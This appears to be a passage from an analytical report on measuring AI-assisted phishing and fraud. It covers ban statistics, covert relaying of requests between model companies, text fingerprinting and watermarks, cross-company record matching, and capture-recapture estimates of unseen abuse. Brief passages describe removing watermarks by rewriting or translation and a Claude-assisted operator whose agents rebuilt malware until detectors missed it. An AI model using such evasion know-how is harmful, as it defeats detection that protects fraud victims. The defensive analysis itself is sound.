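|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that use a model | 1,000 | 1,200 | up 20% |
| Campaigns on monitored services | 800 | 600 | down 25% |
| Bans | 400 | 300 | down 25% |
| Campaigns that no provider catches | 600 | 900 | up 50% |

Bans fall by a quarter while abuse rises by a fifth. If *N* is the number of campaigns, *m* the share on monitored services and *d* the share of those that providers catch, then the number of bans is

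*B* = *N* × *m* × *d*.

If a provider publishes only *B*, readers can't tell which of the three has changed. A provider that knows its own *d* exactly can divide 300 by 0.5 and correctly conclude that 600 campaigns used monitored services, but that calculation gives no information about the 600 that didn't.

Better enforcement can produce the same pattern. Suppose providers raise their detection rate from 50% to 75%, and half of the 800 operators on monitored services respond by leaving. Providers then catch 75% of the remaining 400, so bans fall from 400 to 300 even though detection has improved. The change might be worthwhile if the operators who left now have worse tools, but the ban count doesn't show whether they do.

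Recipient-side counts can help detect the movement. Suppose an email platform finds 30% of all campaigns in both years, and so counts 300 and then 360. The ratio of bans to campaigns found by the platform falls from 1.33 to 0.83. This is a fall of 37.5%, the same as the proportional fall in *m* from 80% to 50%. The platform doesn't need to know where any campaign got its text.

The calculation assumes that both detection rates stay constant. If no operators had left and the providers' detection rate had dropped from 50% to about 31%, the ratio would have fallen by the same amount. Providers could check for such a drop by setting up test accounts that behave like known scammers and recording each year how many they catch. The platform usually can't tell which campaigns used a model, so it would have to count all phishing, and a large rise in campaigns written by hand would look like a move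 to local models. A falling ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but the two counts alone aren't enough to estimate how much misuse the providers don't see.

### When a request goes to a different model

Some use that seems to happen outside a provider's view still appears in its logs. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way, the vast majority to Opus models, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged about 56 requests, no more than an ordinary user might send.

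Anthropic says DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did something similar with selected customers who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. The phone maker Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then replayed the conversations through Claude to produce training data.

*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), says that Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the relaying, and that DeepSeek did not reply to an inquiry sent outside office hours. Moonshot had earlier said that the gains in Kimi K3 came from its own design work and not from distillation, as 佘 notes, but that does not answer the charge of relaying. China's commerce ministry also addressed distillation, calling American officials' accusations baseless, according to *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) from the Chinese business news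 site 财新网 (Caixin). The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating both companies over the user data.

Anthropic competes with both companies, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind its accusation. But the account is specific, and neither company denied it to Bloomberg. The regulator's investigation also suggests that Chinese officials think the matter is serious enough to check.

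If Anthropic is right, a user can honestly name the wrong model. One person whom Anthropic thinks likely had ties to the Chinese military asked what he believed was Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single target, and the request went to Anthropic. In the same way, Anthropic could have logged requests from a scammer who had avoided American services, but under Moonshot's fraudulent account details instead of the scammer's own. Police who later found the scammer's Kimi account would ask Moonshot for the records and have no reason to ask Anthropic.

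Relaying could also distort counts. The same request may appear in both companies' records, so adding their totals would count it twice. When Anthropic bans the relay accounts, its ban count rises by thousands, although it has removed one company's access and can no longer see any fraud that was passing through those accounts. These problems don't arise when someone downloads Kimi's weights and runs the model on their own computer, because no company forwards the request.

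Substitution can also go the other way. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers who send requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one, and cites benchmark tests by CISPA, a German research centre, on access sold as Gemini 2.5. A criminal who paid for a closed model may therefore be using an open-weight one without knowing it.

### Tracing text back to a model

Analysts could measure the move to open-weight models directly if an email's text showed which model wrote it, but the simplest clue, what a model calls itself, is unreliable. China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026) describes Kimi introducing itself as Claude. That could happen because Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, because the training data included web pages that contained them, or because Claude was answering.

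A text fingerprint is a statistical pattern of word choice and phrasing that is typical of one model. Identifying which model wrote an email is harder than deciding whether AI wrote it, because there are many models to tell apart. Fingerprinting works best when the investigator can question the model. A researcher who meets a suspicious persona on a dating app can send it chosen questions and compare the answers with those of known models. With an email, the investigator has only one short text, which the operator may have edited.

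As with rare scam accounts, most fingerprint matches will be wrong if few emails come from the model. If a model wrote 2% of phishing emails, and a fingerprint classifier had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, only about 27% of its matches would be correct, which is far too low to justify accusing a provider's customer. If its error rates were well tested, the classifier could still help estimate the model's share of all phishing, using the same kind of correction as for AI-written email in general.

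Open-weight models make this correction difficult. Anyone can retrain one, so there may be thousands of variants, and a classifier that wasn't trained on a variant will assign it to the closest known model. Distillation adds to the problem because it trains one model to answer like another. If Alibaba's Qwen models were trained on Claude's transcripts, as Anthropic says, some of their emails may look like Claude's. An analyst might then attribute abuse from downloaded models to a monitored service, and miss the movement they were trying to measure.

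A watermark is a pattern that the provider adds on purpose. In the best-known design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before the model chooses each new token. The software then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but someone who has the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text of *T* tokens should contain about *T*/2 green ones, and the test statistic for a text with *g* green tokens is

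*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / (√*T* / 2).

Suppose that 70% of the tokens in watermarked text are green, compared with about 50% in unmarked text. A 200-token email would then have about 140 green tokens instead of 100, which gives a *z* of 5.7. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in 100 million times. A 25-token text message would have about 17.5 green tokens instead of 12.5, which gives a *z* of only 2. About 2% of unmarked messages would score that high, so a search of a million of them would turn up roughly 20,000 false matches.

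Watermarks can work at scale. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that it had tested its watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. But an operator can weaken a watermark by rewriting the text, or remove it by having another model translate the text. An operator who runs an open-weight model can just turn the watermark off, because they control the software that picks each token, which is what adds the watermark. Some researchers have tried training the pattern into the weights instead, but further training can remove it.

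A watermark therefore identifies text only if the provider uses one and the customer doesn't remove it. If Anthropic used a watermark, it would correctly identify Claude as the writer of an answer that Moonshot had relayed, even though the user would name Kimi. Finding no watermark would mean very little, since the email could come from an open-weight model, a closed model without a watermark, or a person. A provider that has stored its outputs often doesn't need a watermark, because it can search its records for the text of the email and, if it finds a match, identify the account.

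## Matching records held by different organisations

A model provider can search its stored outputs for a suspicious email only if somebody sends it the email or a detail from it. The email platform usually has no reason to send it and doesn't know which provider to ask. When companies do compare records, they tend to start from one report and a few indicators.

### From a reported message to a banned account

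Suppose a customer reports the fake Larkfield notice. An analyst at the email platform pulls out the details another company could search for, such as the domain of the login page, the sending address, a phone number in the signature and an unusual sentence. The analyst adds the dates each was in use and a note on how sure the platform is that the message is fraudulent.

The model provider searches its own logs for the domain and the sending address. The domain may appear in a prompt if the operator asked the model to put the link under a button, and the sending address may have been used to open an account. Suppose the search returns six accounts. An investigator reads the relevant conversations and finds that one account belongs to a customer who pasted in the notice to ask whether it was genuine. The other five were used to request the same notice in three languages and were paid for with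 the same card, so the provider bans them.

The provider's reply can be more useful than the original tip. If it shows that the operator asked the model to prepare notices for two more domains, the platform can block both before any email goes out. A reply of "no match" is also useful, though it could mean that the operator used another model or that the provider had already deleted the logs. Companies often share less than this, partly because the law limits what they may disclose.

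Providers also send leads to other companies. Security Affairs' *OpenAI bans ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian, Chinese cyber ops* describes ScopeCreep, a malware operation whose developer used ChatGPT. OpenAI reported the operation to industry partners, who took down the online repository that held the malicious code.

A company can need outside help even when it holds both provider-side and recipient-side records. A group known as SweetSpecter used ChatGPT and also sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's filters blocked the emails, but OpenAI says industry partners played a key role in identifying the attempts.

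### Exact matches, similar text and timing

The simplest search looks for an identical string, which both companies must first write the same way, for example by putting email addresses in lower case. OpenAI reports matching at least one ChatGPT account to a phishing sender this way. It also relied on looser evidence about who ran the accounts, including their targets and similarities between their code and malware that the security companies Volexity and Proofpoint had already described. The dates also fit, since Volexity had detected the phishing between June and August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*.

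Exact indicators go out of date at different speeds. A file's fingerprint changes whenever the operator alters a single byte. GTG-20006, Anthropic's name for the Russian espionage operator who automated phishing with Claude, had AI agents check whether security products detected the malware and rebuild it until they no longer did. A fingerprint of one version would not have matched the next. A domain lasts a little longer because the operator has to buy and set up a replacement.

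When an operator varies the wording, an exact search fails, so analysts have to measure similarity. A common method breaks each text into overlapping runs of three words, then divides the number of runs that the two texts share by the number that appear in either. The message "Your payment of £240 has been blocked. Please confirm your details." has 11 words and so nine runs. If the operator changes £240 to £310, three of those runs change. The two versions then share six of the 12 runs that appear in either, a similarity of 50%. In a 200-word email the same edit would leave the similarity at 97%, so the method works much better on emails than on text messages.

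A model can reword every copy so thoroughly that no run of words survives. Analysts can then use software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Comparing these lists can match a notice to its translation, but it will also match Larkfield's real notices, which say much the same thing.

Large searches produce many false matches even with a strict matching rule. Checking 1,000 reported messages against 10 million stored outputs requires 10 billion comparisons. If one unrelated pair in a million satisfies the rule, the search returns 10,000 false matches.

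Providers have mostly matched text against public material. Anthropic found that a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, was identical to text Claude had generated, and that some headlines at the Russian news agency RIA Novosti differed slightly from Claude's versions. OpenAI (2025) matched ChatGPT outputs to the posts and profiles of three invented organisations on X. Private messages are harder to match because the provider can't search them. In one investment scam, OpenAI's investigator received WhatsApp messages that described a group chat among half a dozen supposed investors. OpenAI could tell that the scammers had written every part because they had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block.

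Timing can connect records that share no text. About 70 sites run by the French advertising agency published almost identical articles on the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which independent newsrooms would hardly ever do. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), a report on attacks through hotel Wi-Fi, includes a search for programs or compressed files that appeared on a computer within two minutes of the computer testing a new connection. Microsoft warns that not everything the search finds will be malicious.

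A single coincidence in time is weak evidence. Suppose an unrelated account has a 1 in 20 chance of being active in any given half-hour. If a campaign sent messages in three separate half-hours, about 1,250 of 10 million unrelated accounts would have been active in all three by chance. With six half-hours, the expected number would be less than one. The true numbers would be much higher, because this calculation treats the half-hours as independent, while people in one time zone work similar hours.

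### Why innocent accounts match

Shared network addresses cause many false matches. For example, commercial VPNs and mobile phone companies put many customers behind one address. Resellers create the same problem for model providers. Some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used to copy Claude's abilities also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who treated shared accounts as proof of a single operator would have mistaken three companies for one.

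Anthropic found a shared VPN exit in two of three related surveillance cases in China. It linked all three to local security bodies, mainly because of what the users wrote and whom they monitored. The shared exit alone would have been weak evidence that the cases were connected.

A cloud company may give a scammer's old IP address to a new customer within hours, so investigators who search without dates can blame the new customer. A stolen API key likewise leads them to its innocent owner. They can also wrongly link unrelated criminals who send out identical phishing files, because many criminals buy the same kit.

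Some leads are wrong from the start. An analyst who copies the first link in a phishing email may report an innocent company whose site merely forwarded the visitor. An operator could also report a rival's domain or a legitimate one to get it blocked.

Investigators therefore look for several kinds of evidence that are unlikely to coincide by chance. In *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues (2026) at the security company ReliaQuest concluded with high confidence that one actor ran four imitation Microsoft domains. The domains had the same registration details, and several times they appeared seconds apart in a single browsing session. Either fact alone might be a coincidence, but both together are hard to explain unless one actor ran the domains.

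### How much a good lead improves a detector

A lead helps because it narrows the provider's search. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be very good for a real detector. A provider could run it on all 10 million of its accounts, 1,000 of them abusive, or only on 5,000 accounts, 200 of them abusive, that are connected to domains reported by an email platform.

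| Accounts searched | Abusive accounts | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| 5,000 tied to reported domains | 200 | 180 | about 5 | 97% |

Both rows use the same detector. A flag multiplies the odds that an account is abusive by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. Among all accounts, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 11. Among the linked accounts, they start at 1 to 24, so a flag raises them to 37.5 to 1.

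If an investigator needs half an hour for each flagged account, the full search takes about 5,450 hours and the narrow one about 93. The narrow search is a good way to find people to investigate, but its count would be far too low. It finds only 180 of the 1,000 abusive accounts, because 800 have no connection to a reported domain.

The provider can also set a lower detection threshold for the linked accounts. If this raised the sensitivity to 98% and the false-positive rate to 2%, searching only those accounts would produce 196 true flags and 96 false ones, so about two thirds of the flags would be correct. Searching all accounts at the same threshold would produce nearly 200,000 false flags.

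The 97% depends on the quality of the lead. If the 5,000 accounts shared only a popular VPN address, and five of them were abusive, fewer than half of the flags would be correct. The false-positive rate could also be higher among linked accounts than elsewhere. Many people who mention a reported domain to a chatbot are asking whether it is a scam, and their conversations contain the same fraudulent text as the operator's. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent linked accounts, it would produce 240 false flags, and only 43% of all flags would be correct. The provider would have to check whether each user asked the chatbot to write the message or to assess it.

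### Standard formats and private matching

Analysts can exchange a few indicators by email, but for thousands a day they need a format that software can read. The most widely used is STIX, which OASIS, an industry standards body, maintains. A STIX indicator contains a pattern to search for and the date from which it is valid. It can also have an expiry date and a confidence score. TAXII, a companion standard, defines how one organisation's server passes these records to another's. Many organisations also use MISP, an open-source platform for storing and exchanging indicators.

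A recipient can use a STIX record called a sighting to report how many times it saw an indicator and when. This reply makes a lead useful to the sender, but recipients don't have to send one. STIX was designed for computer intrusions, and its core has no record type for a prompt. A model provider can use it to describe an account or a domain but has to add its own fields for what the user asked the model to do.

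Senders often attach a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which limits who may see the information. Red restricts it to the people who receive it directly, while clear allows anyone to see it. Sharing a domain that investigators have found with a wide audience protects more people, but it can also warn the operator, who will then abandon the domain.

Sometimes neither company can show the other its list. The email platform may not want to reveal which customers reported a scam, and the model provider can't hand over all its users' addresses. A common first idea is to exchange hashes, the fixed strings that a one-way function produces from each entry, but this protects phone numbers very badly. UK mobile numbers consist of 07 and nine more digits, so there are a billion possibilities, and a good graphics card can hash them all in under a second and find the matches. Adding a secret key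 to the hash stops outsiders from doing this, but not the two companies that share the key.

Private set intersection solves more of the problem. In a well-known version, both companies use a function *H* that turns each address into an element of a mathematical group where raising an element to a power is easy, but working out which power somebody used is practically impossible. The platform chooses a secret number *a* and the provider a secret number *b*. The exchange goes as follows.

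1. For each reported address *x*, the platform sends *H*(*x*)^*a*.
2. The provider raises each value to the power *b* and returns *H*(*x*)^*ab*. It also sends *H*(*y*)^*b* for each of its own account addresses *y*.
3. The platform raises the provider's values to the power *a*, which gives *H*(*y*)^*ab*, and looks for values that appear in both sets.

When *x* and *y* are the same address, the results are equal, because the order of the two powers makes no difference. The platform learns which reported addresses have accounts, and the provider learns only how many addresses the platform sent. For enforcement, the companies would swap roles, because the provider has to find the accounts. If the provider shuffles its replies in the second step, the platform learns only the number of matches, which may be all an analyst needs to estimate the amount of unseen abuse. Google's Password Checkup uses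 a related technique to warn people about leaked passwords without learning the passwords.

The method finds only exact matches, so both companies must first agree on one format for addresses. The method itself does not prevent a company from submitting a million guessed addresses to find out who uses the other company's service, so the parties also need limits on list size and some way to check where the entries came from. A match shows only that the same address is in both lists, so somebody still has to look at the account.

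### The WhatsApp lead

In its account of the Cambodian scam network, OpenAI doesn't say what WhatsApp's tip contained. WhatsApp can't read private messages unless a user reports them, so it probably had phone numbers, group names, sign-up dates, patterns of contact and perhaps some reported conversations.

OpenAI could add information about what the operators were trying to do. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and some members posed as police officers demanding fines. On WhatsApp, a romance scammer and a fake police officer might look unrelated, but activity in the ChatGPT accounts linked them to one network. Those accounts also contained forged passports, legal notices and stock-purchase confirmations. The network used Telegram too, where WhatsApp would have no records.

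The tip about fraud also led to possible evidence of forced labour. Users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI thinks the network was probably in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city known for scam compounds that hold trafficked workers. It could not establish any individual's circumstances, but some of the people behind the banned accounts may themselves have been victims.

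OpenAI shared indicators with other companies and the authorities, but it could not verify the losses that the scammers mentioned. The scammers told victims to send screenshots of their transfers as proof of payment. Even if some of those screenshots reached ChatGPT, they would be weak evidence, since this network forged financial documents. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges would have records of the actual transfers. To use those records, an investigator would need the account numbers or wallet addresses from the scammers' payment instructions, and the banks and exchanges would have to search for them and report a total, but OpenAI mentions no such result.

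WhatsApp could improve on the other estimate, that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, by counting how many people the network's phone numbers contacted and how many of them replied. It could do this without reading any messages. The result would still not be a count of victims, but it would not depend on what the scammers told one another.

Each company can also see how operators react to the other's enforcement. After WhatsApp banned the operators' groups in the earlier investment scam, the operators used ChatGPT to write messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. OpenAI could see from this that they were still active and trying to keep their targets.

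### Three reports on attacks through hotel Wi-Fi

In the summer of 2026, three companies described overlapping attacks on people who used hotel Wi-Fi. A laptop normally relies on its network's gateway to look up the addresses of websites. The attackers had taken control of gateways, so they could send a guest who tried to open a Microsoft page to an imitation. Some imitations offered malware disguised as a software update. Others asked the guest to enter a code on Microsoft's real sign-in page, which gave the attackers access to the guest's account.

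| | ReliaQuest | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 23 July 2026 | 31 July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Dates of the activity | Since June 2026 or earlier | Phishing since February, hotel networks since early May | Between December 2025 and August 2026, the period of the whole report |
| Main evidence | Network traffic from affected organisations, domain registrations | Malware, the operators' control panel, attacks on Microsoft 365 accounts | The operator's use of Claude |
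| How the attackers got into the Wi-Fi systems | Probably exposed management pages and weak passwords | Not yet known, perhaps through shared suppliers | Compromised administrator logins, with at least three Wi-Fi vendors affected |
| Targets | Business travellers in many industries | Travellers, at hotels and similar venues in several countries | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, across all the operator's work |
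| Attribution | None, but methods similar to APT28's | Midnight Blizzard | Consistent with Midnight Blizzard |

The ReliaQuest and Microsoft reports are very strongly linked, because all seven domains and network addresses that Capraro and colleagues listed in the ReliaQuest report are among Microsoft's twelve indicators. Microsoft added three network addresses and two file fingerprints. Microsoft had read ReliaQuest's report, so the overlap isn't an independent confirmation. But Microsoft gives first-seen dates before 23 July for six of the seven, the earliest being 28 April. It may have found some of those dates by searching its old logs after ReliaQuest published the indicators. Making such searches possible is a good reason to publish indicators.

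Anthropic itself writes that Microsoft's report covers the method of theft and malware delivery that GTG-20006 used. Both companies describe fake updates, malware that stops a computer from receiving new virus definitions, and the sign-in code trick. Anthropic lists a piece of malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found that the main malware installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service". The name would be weak evidence on its own, because malware developers choose dull names to avoid notice. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with its investigation, so the accounts aren't independent here either.

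Anthropic's records helped explain how the attackers gained access, which Microsoft and ReliaQuest had not established. Microsoft had noticed that the affected networks used similar equipment and management systems, and suspected that the attackers had reached a shared service, but it was still investigating how. ReliaQuest had only a guess, held with low-to-medium confidence. Anthropic reported that the operator had compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and had used administrators' logins to redirect the traffic.

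The provider's records also changed what was known about the targets. Capraro and colleagues saw traffic from organisations in finance, law, health care, energy and retail, and reasonably concluded that the attackers were not interested in a particular industry. Every guest's traffic on a compromised network went to the attackers, but Anthropic saw that the operator then combined hotel guest records with data stolen from the guests' devices and concentrated on people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

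Microsoft suggests that AI may have helped write the password-stealing program, based on its tidy explanatory comments, which included notes on how to avoid Microsoft's own detections. Anthropic could directly see its model doing this kind of work. Microsoft and ReliaQuest could show how widely the attacks had spread, which Anthropic could not learn from the operator's conversations alone.

The attributions need more caution. APT28 is a Russian military intelligence group, while the American and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Capraro and colleagues did not attribute the campaign to APT28 because the only evidence was similar methods, with no shared infrastructure or code. They also noted that these attackers redirected all traffic instead of selected requests, which seemed careless for APT28. Microsoft saw the same resemblance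 but attributed the campaign to Midnight Blizzard because its phishing technique, email theft and choice of victims were similar to those in an earlier group of attacks. If Microsoft is right, an analyst who matched the campaign by its most striking method would have attributed it to the wrong intelligence service.

Anthropic says only that its attribution is consistent with public reporting, so the attribution should not count as fully independent evidence that Midnight Blizzard was responsible. Anthropic does add some evidence of its own, such as a Russian-speaking operator and targets that would interest the Russian state.

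An analyst who collected campaign names from the three reports could easily record three campaigns, and this double counting would distort any estimate based on the overlap between the companies' lists. CaptiveCrunch is Microsoft's name for the attacks through hotel Wi-Fi and similar networks, while Anthropic's GTG-20006 covers everything the operator did, including the theft of a drone company's software and the takeover of Ukrainian officials' WhatsApp accounts, so treating the two names as synonyms would also be a mistake. A shared record would need one identifier for the operator and another for each campaign.

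### Existing exchanges

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, is the main information exchange among model developers. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three subjects: flaws in models, threats, and worrying capabilities.

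Fraud does not fit these categories well, because the Frontier Model Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. Someone who uses Claude to write the Larkfield notice is not attacking Claude. Copying a model's abilities fits the definition better, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Forum to share signs of such copying.

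The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. It calls the exchange a success but doesn't show how many attacks the sharing stopped. Frontier Model Forum (2026) also argues that governments should not confuse information sharing with incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after something has gone wrong. That distinction is sensible because a lead about a live phishing domain needs to arrive within hours, while an incident report can take weeks and still be useful.

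The other large exchanges were built for particular kinds of abuse rather than for AI.

| Exchange | Who takes part | What they pass on | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers | Model flaws, attacks on models, worrying capabilities | General descriptions |
| Global Signal Exchange | Google and other technology companies, anti-scam and internet-security bodies | Scam web addresses and other signs of fraud | In the 2024 pilot, Google shared over 100,000 addresses and received over a million signals |
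| Lantern | Technology companies, including Discord, Google, Meta, Roblox and Snap | Accounts, web addresses, keywords and file fingerprints linked to child sexual exploitation | More than a million signals by the end of 2024, and about 100,000 accounts acted on that year |
| APWG's eCrime Exchange | Banks, security companies, police and others | Phishing addresses and related indicators | Regular counts of phishing, but not of what recipients did with the data |

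Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation announced the Global Signal Exchange in October 2024. It is the closest fit for the Larkfield campaign, because an email platform, a browser, a bank and a model provider can all use a report of a scam domain. But the number of signals in the exchange is a poor measure of the protection it provides, because many may be duplicates and some may concern domains that criminals abandoned before anyone looked them up.

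The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation online, launched Lantern in November 2023 so that companies could share signals about such activity. Companies must treat a signal as a clue and review the account under their own policies before acting. In the pilot, the file-storage company Mega shared web addresses that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. This result is more informative than the number of signals shared because it shows what one company did with another's data. But Meta might have found some of the accounts anyway. To know how much Mega's data added, Meta would have to record which accounts its own systems had already flagged.

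Banks can be good sources of leads because they hear from victims. Meta said in 2024 that information from British banks had helped it remove about 20,000 accounts run by concert-ticket scammers. A model provider could use such reports if they included the scam's domains, phone numbers and wording as well as the payments.

Some anti-phishing lists are public, such as PhishTank, where volunteers submit suspicious addresses and vote on whether they are phishing. Small organisations can use the list without joining anything, but the Larkfield operator can also check it and buy a new domain once the current one is listed.

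## Estimating how much abuse nobody sees

Once a model provider and an email platform have matched their records, they know how many campaigns both found. An analyst can use that number to estimate how many campaigns neither found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists net some fish, mark them, release them and later net a second sample. If a tenth of the second sample has marks, the first net probably caught about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

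### Two lists and their overlap

Suppose that in one year model providers find 200 phishing campaigns that used AI, email platforms find 300, and 30 campaigns are on both lists. The platforms therefore found 15% of the providers' 200 campaigns. If they also found 15% of all the others, their 300 campaigns are 15% of the total, which must be 300 / 0.15 = 2,000. For lists of *A* and *B* campaigns with *m* in common, the estimate is

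*N* = *A* × *B* / *m*.

The providers and platforms together found 200 + 300 − 30 = 470 campaigns, so both missed about 1,530 of the estimated 2,000. Dividing the number of campaigns on each list by the estimated total gives that list's sensitivity, as *Hepatitis A surveillance* does for two sources of hepatitis cases. The providers' sensitivity is 10%, the platforms' is 15%, and their combined sensitivity is 23.5%.

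The simple formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when the overlap is zero. The hepatitis study therefore uses Chapman's correction,

*N* = (*A* + 1)(*B* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1,

which gives 1,951 campaigns in this example, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1,360 to 2,540. With lists a tenth of the size (20 and 30 campaigns, three of them shared), the simple formula gives 200 and Chapman's gives 162. The interval then runs from about 42 to 282, so its lower end is below the 47 campaigns already found. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* had the same trouble with three lists that shared few patients.

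These intervals allow only for chance. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions that the formula also requires: the lists are independent, the matching is accurate, every case has the same chance of appearing on a list, and nobody enters or leaves the population. The French study met the last condition easily because everyone in its population had died. Phishing campaigns start and stop, so both lists have to cover the same period, and analysts should date each campaign by when it was active. Otherwise a campaign that a provider caught in December and a platform caught in January would appear on lists for different years and never match. The other three conditions are harder to meet.

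### Campaigns that one list rarely catches

Suppose that 800 of the 2,000 campaigns use open-weight models that no provider monitors, and the other 1,200 use hosted models. The providers can't find any of the 800, but the estimate can still be right. If the platforms catch 15% of both kinds, they find 180 hosted campaigns and 120 open-weight ones. They also find 15% of the providers' 200, so the overlap is still 30 and the estimate is still 2,000. Like the marked fish, the campaigns on the providers' list are used to measure what share the platforms catch. That measurement is accurate as long as those campaigns are as easy for the platforms to catch as the rest.

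Operators who run their own models might also be better at avoiding spam filters. If the platforms catch 20% of the 1,200 hosted campaigns and 7.5% of the 800 open-weight ones, they still find 300 (240 and 60). But those 300 now include 40 of the 200 campaigns the providers found, so the estimate falls to 200 × 300 / 40 = 1,500. In effect, each open-weight campaign counts as 7.5 / 20 = 0.375 of a campaign, which makes the total 1,200 + 300. If another 200 operators moved from hosted to open-weight models, the estimate would fall again, to 1,375, while 2,000 campaigns were still running.

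The error can also go the other way. Operators with small, weak models may write clumsier emails, which platforms may catch more often. If the platforms catch 10% of hosted campaigns and 22.5% of open-weight ones, the overlap is 20 and the estimate is 3,000. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that assuming equal chances of capture can bias the estimated total in arbitrary ways.

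Analysts can sometimes correct for uneven capture by splitting the lists into groups and estimating each group separately. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 campaigns are large and 1,600 are small. Providers catch 30% of the large ones and 5% of the small ones, and platforms catch 45% and 7.5%. The lists again have 200 and 300 campaigns, but the overlap is 60 because both tend to catch the large ones, so the estimate is only 200 × 300 / 60 = 1,000. Separate calculations give 120 × 180 / 54 = 400 large campaigns and 80 × 120 / 6 = 1,600 small ones, which add up to the correct 2,000. Splitting by size works because both lists record it, but the same method can't correct for open-weight models because the provider list contains no campaigns that use them.

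### Lists that depend on each other

The exchanges that help companies catch operators also distort this estimate. Suppose the platforms send leads to the providers, whose investigators follow them up instead of looking for other campaigns. The providers' list still has 200 campaigns, but the overlap doubles from 30 to 60, so the estimate falls from 2,000 to 1,000 with no change in abuse. If the leads add 30 campaigns to the providers' list instead of replacing others, the estimate is 230 × 300 / 60 = 1,150, which is nearly as low. This second error is easy to correct if the providers recorded which campaigns they found only because of a lead. Removing those 30 restores the original list, overlap and estimate.

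Victim reports have this problem too. The FTC (2025) says it referred almost 700 high-loss reports to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024. These referrals are a tiny share of either agency's complaints, but they would all appear in both agencies' data, and estimates for the victims with the largest losses would be the most affected.

Two lists can also depend on each other without any referral. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same news sources. A story that reaches one is therefore likely to reach the other. An analyst who applied the formula to them would find a large overlap and wrongly conclude that few incidents were missing.

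*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that this positive dependence produces an underestimate, and negative dependence an overestimate. Enforcement can cause negative dependence. If providers ban half of the 200 operators on their list before any message goes out, the platforms can't catch those campaigns. The platforms then list 285 campaigns, 15 of which are also on the providers' list, and the estimate is 3,800.

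Matching errors matter just as much. If analysts fail to match ten of the 30 shared campaigns, because the companies gave them different names or the operator changed domains, the estimate rises to 3,000. The table lists these cases, all with a true number of 2,000.

| What happens | Provider list | Platform list | Overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms catch hosted and open-weight campaigns equally often | 200 | 300 | 30 | 2,000 |
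| Platforms catch fewer open-weight campaigns | 200 | 300 | 40 | 1,500 |
| Platforms catch more open-weight campaigns | 200 | 300 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Both lists favour large campaigns | 200 | 300 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Providers follow up platforms' leads instead of finding other campaigns | 200 | 300 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Providers ban half of their operators before any message goes out | 200 | 285 | 15 | 3,800 |
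| Analysts miss a third of the matches | 200 | 300 | 20 | 3,000 |

An analyst who sees an overlap of 60 can't tell from the counts whether it comes from shared leads, a preference for large campaigns, or a total of only 1,000 campaigns.

The result also depends on what the lists count. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied capture-recapture to two sets of phishing reports over 80 days. It estimated that the reports covered about 40% of scams but 80% of the blocks of network addresses that phishers used. One block can host many scams, so investigators have more chances to notice it. Treating the 80% as the share of scams reported would put the unseen share at 20% instead of about 60%.

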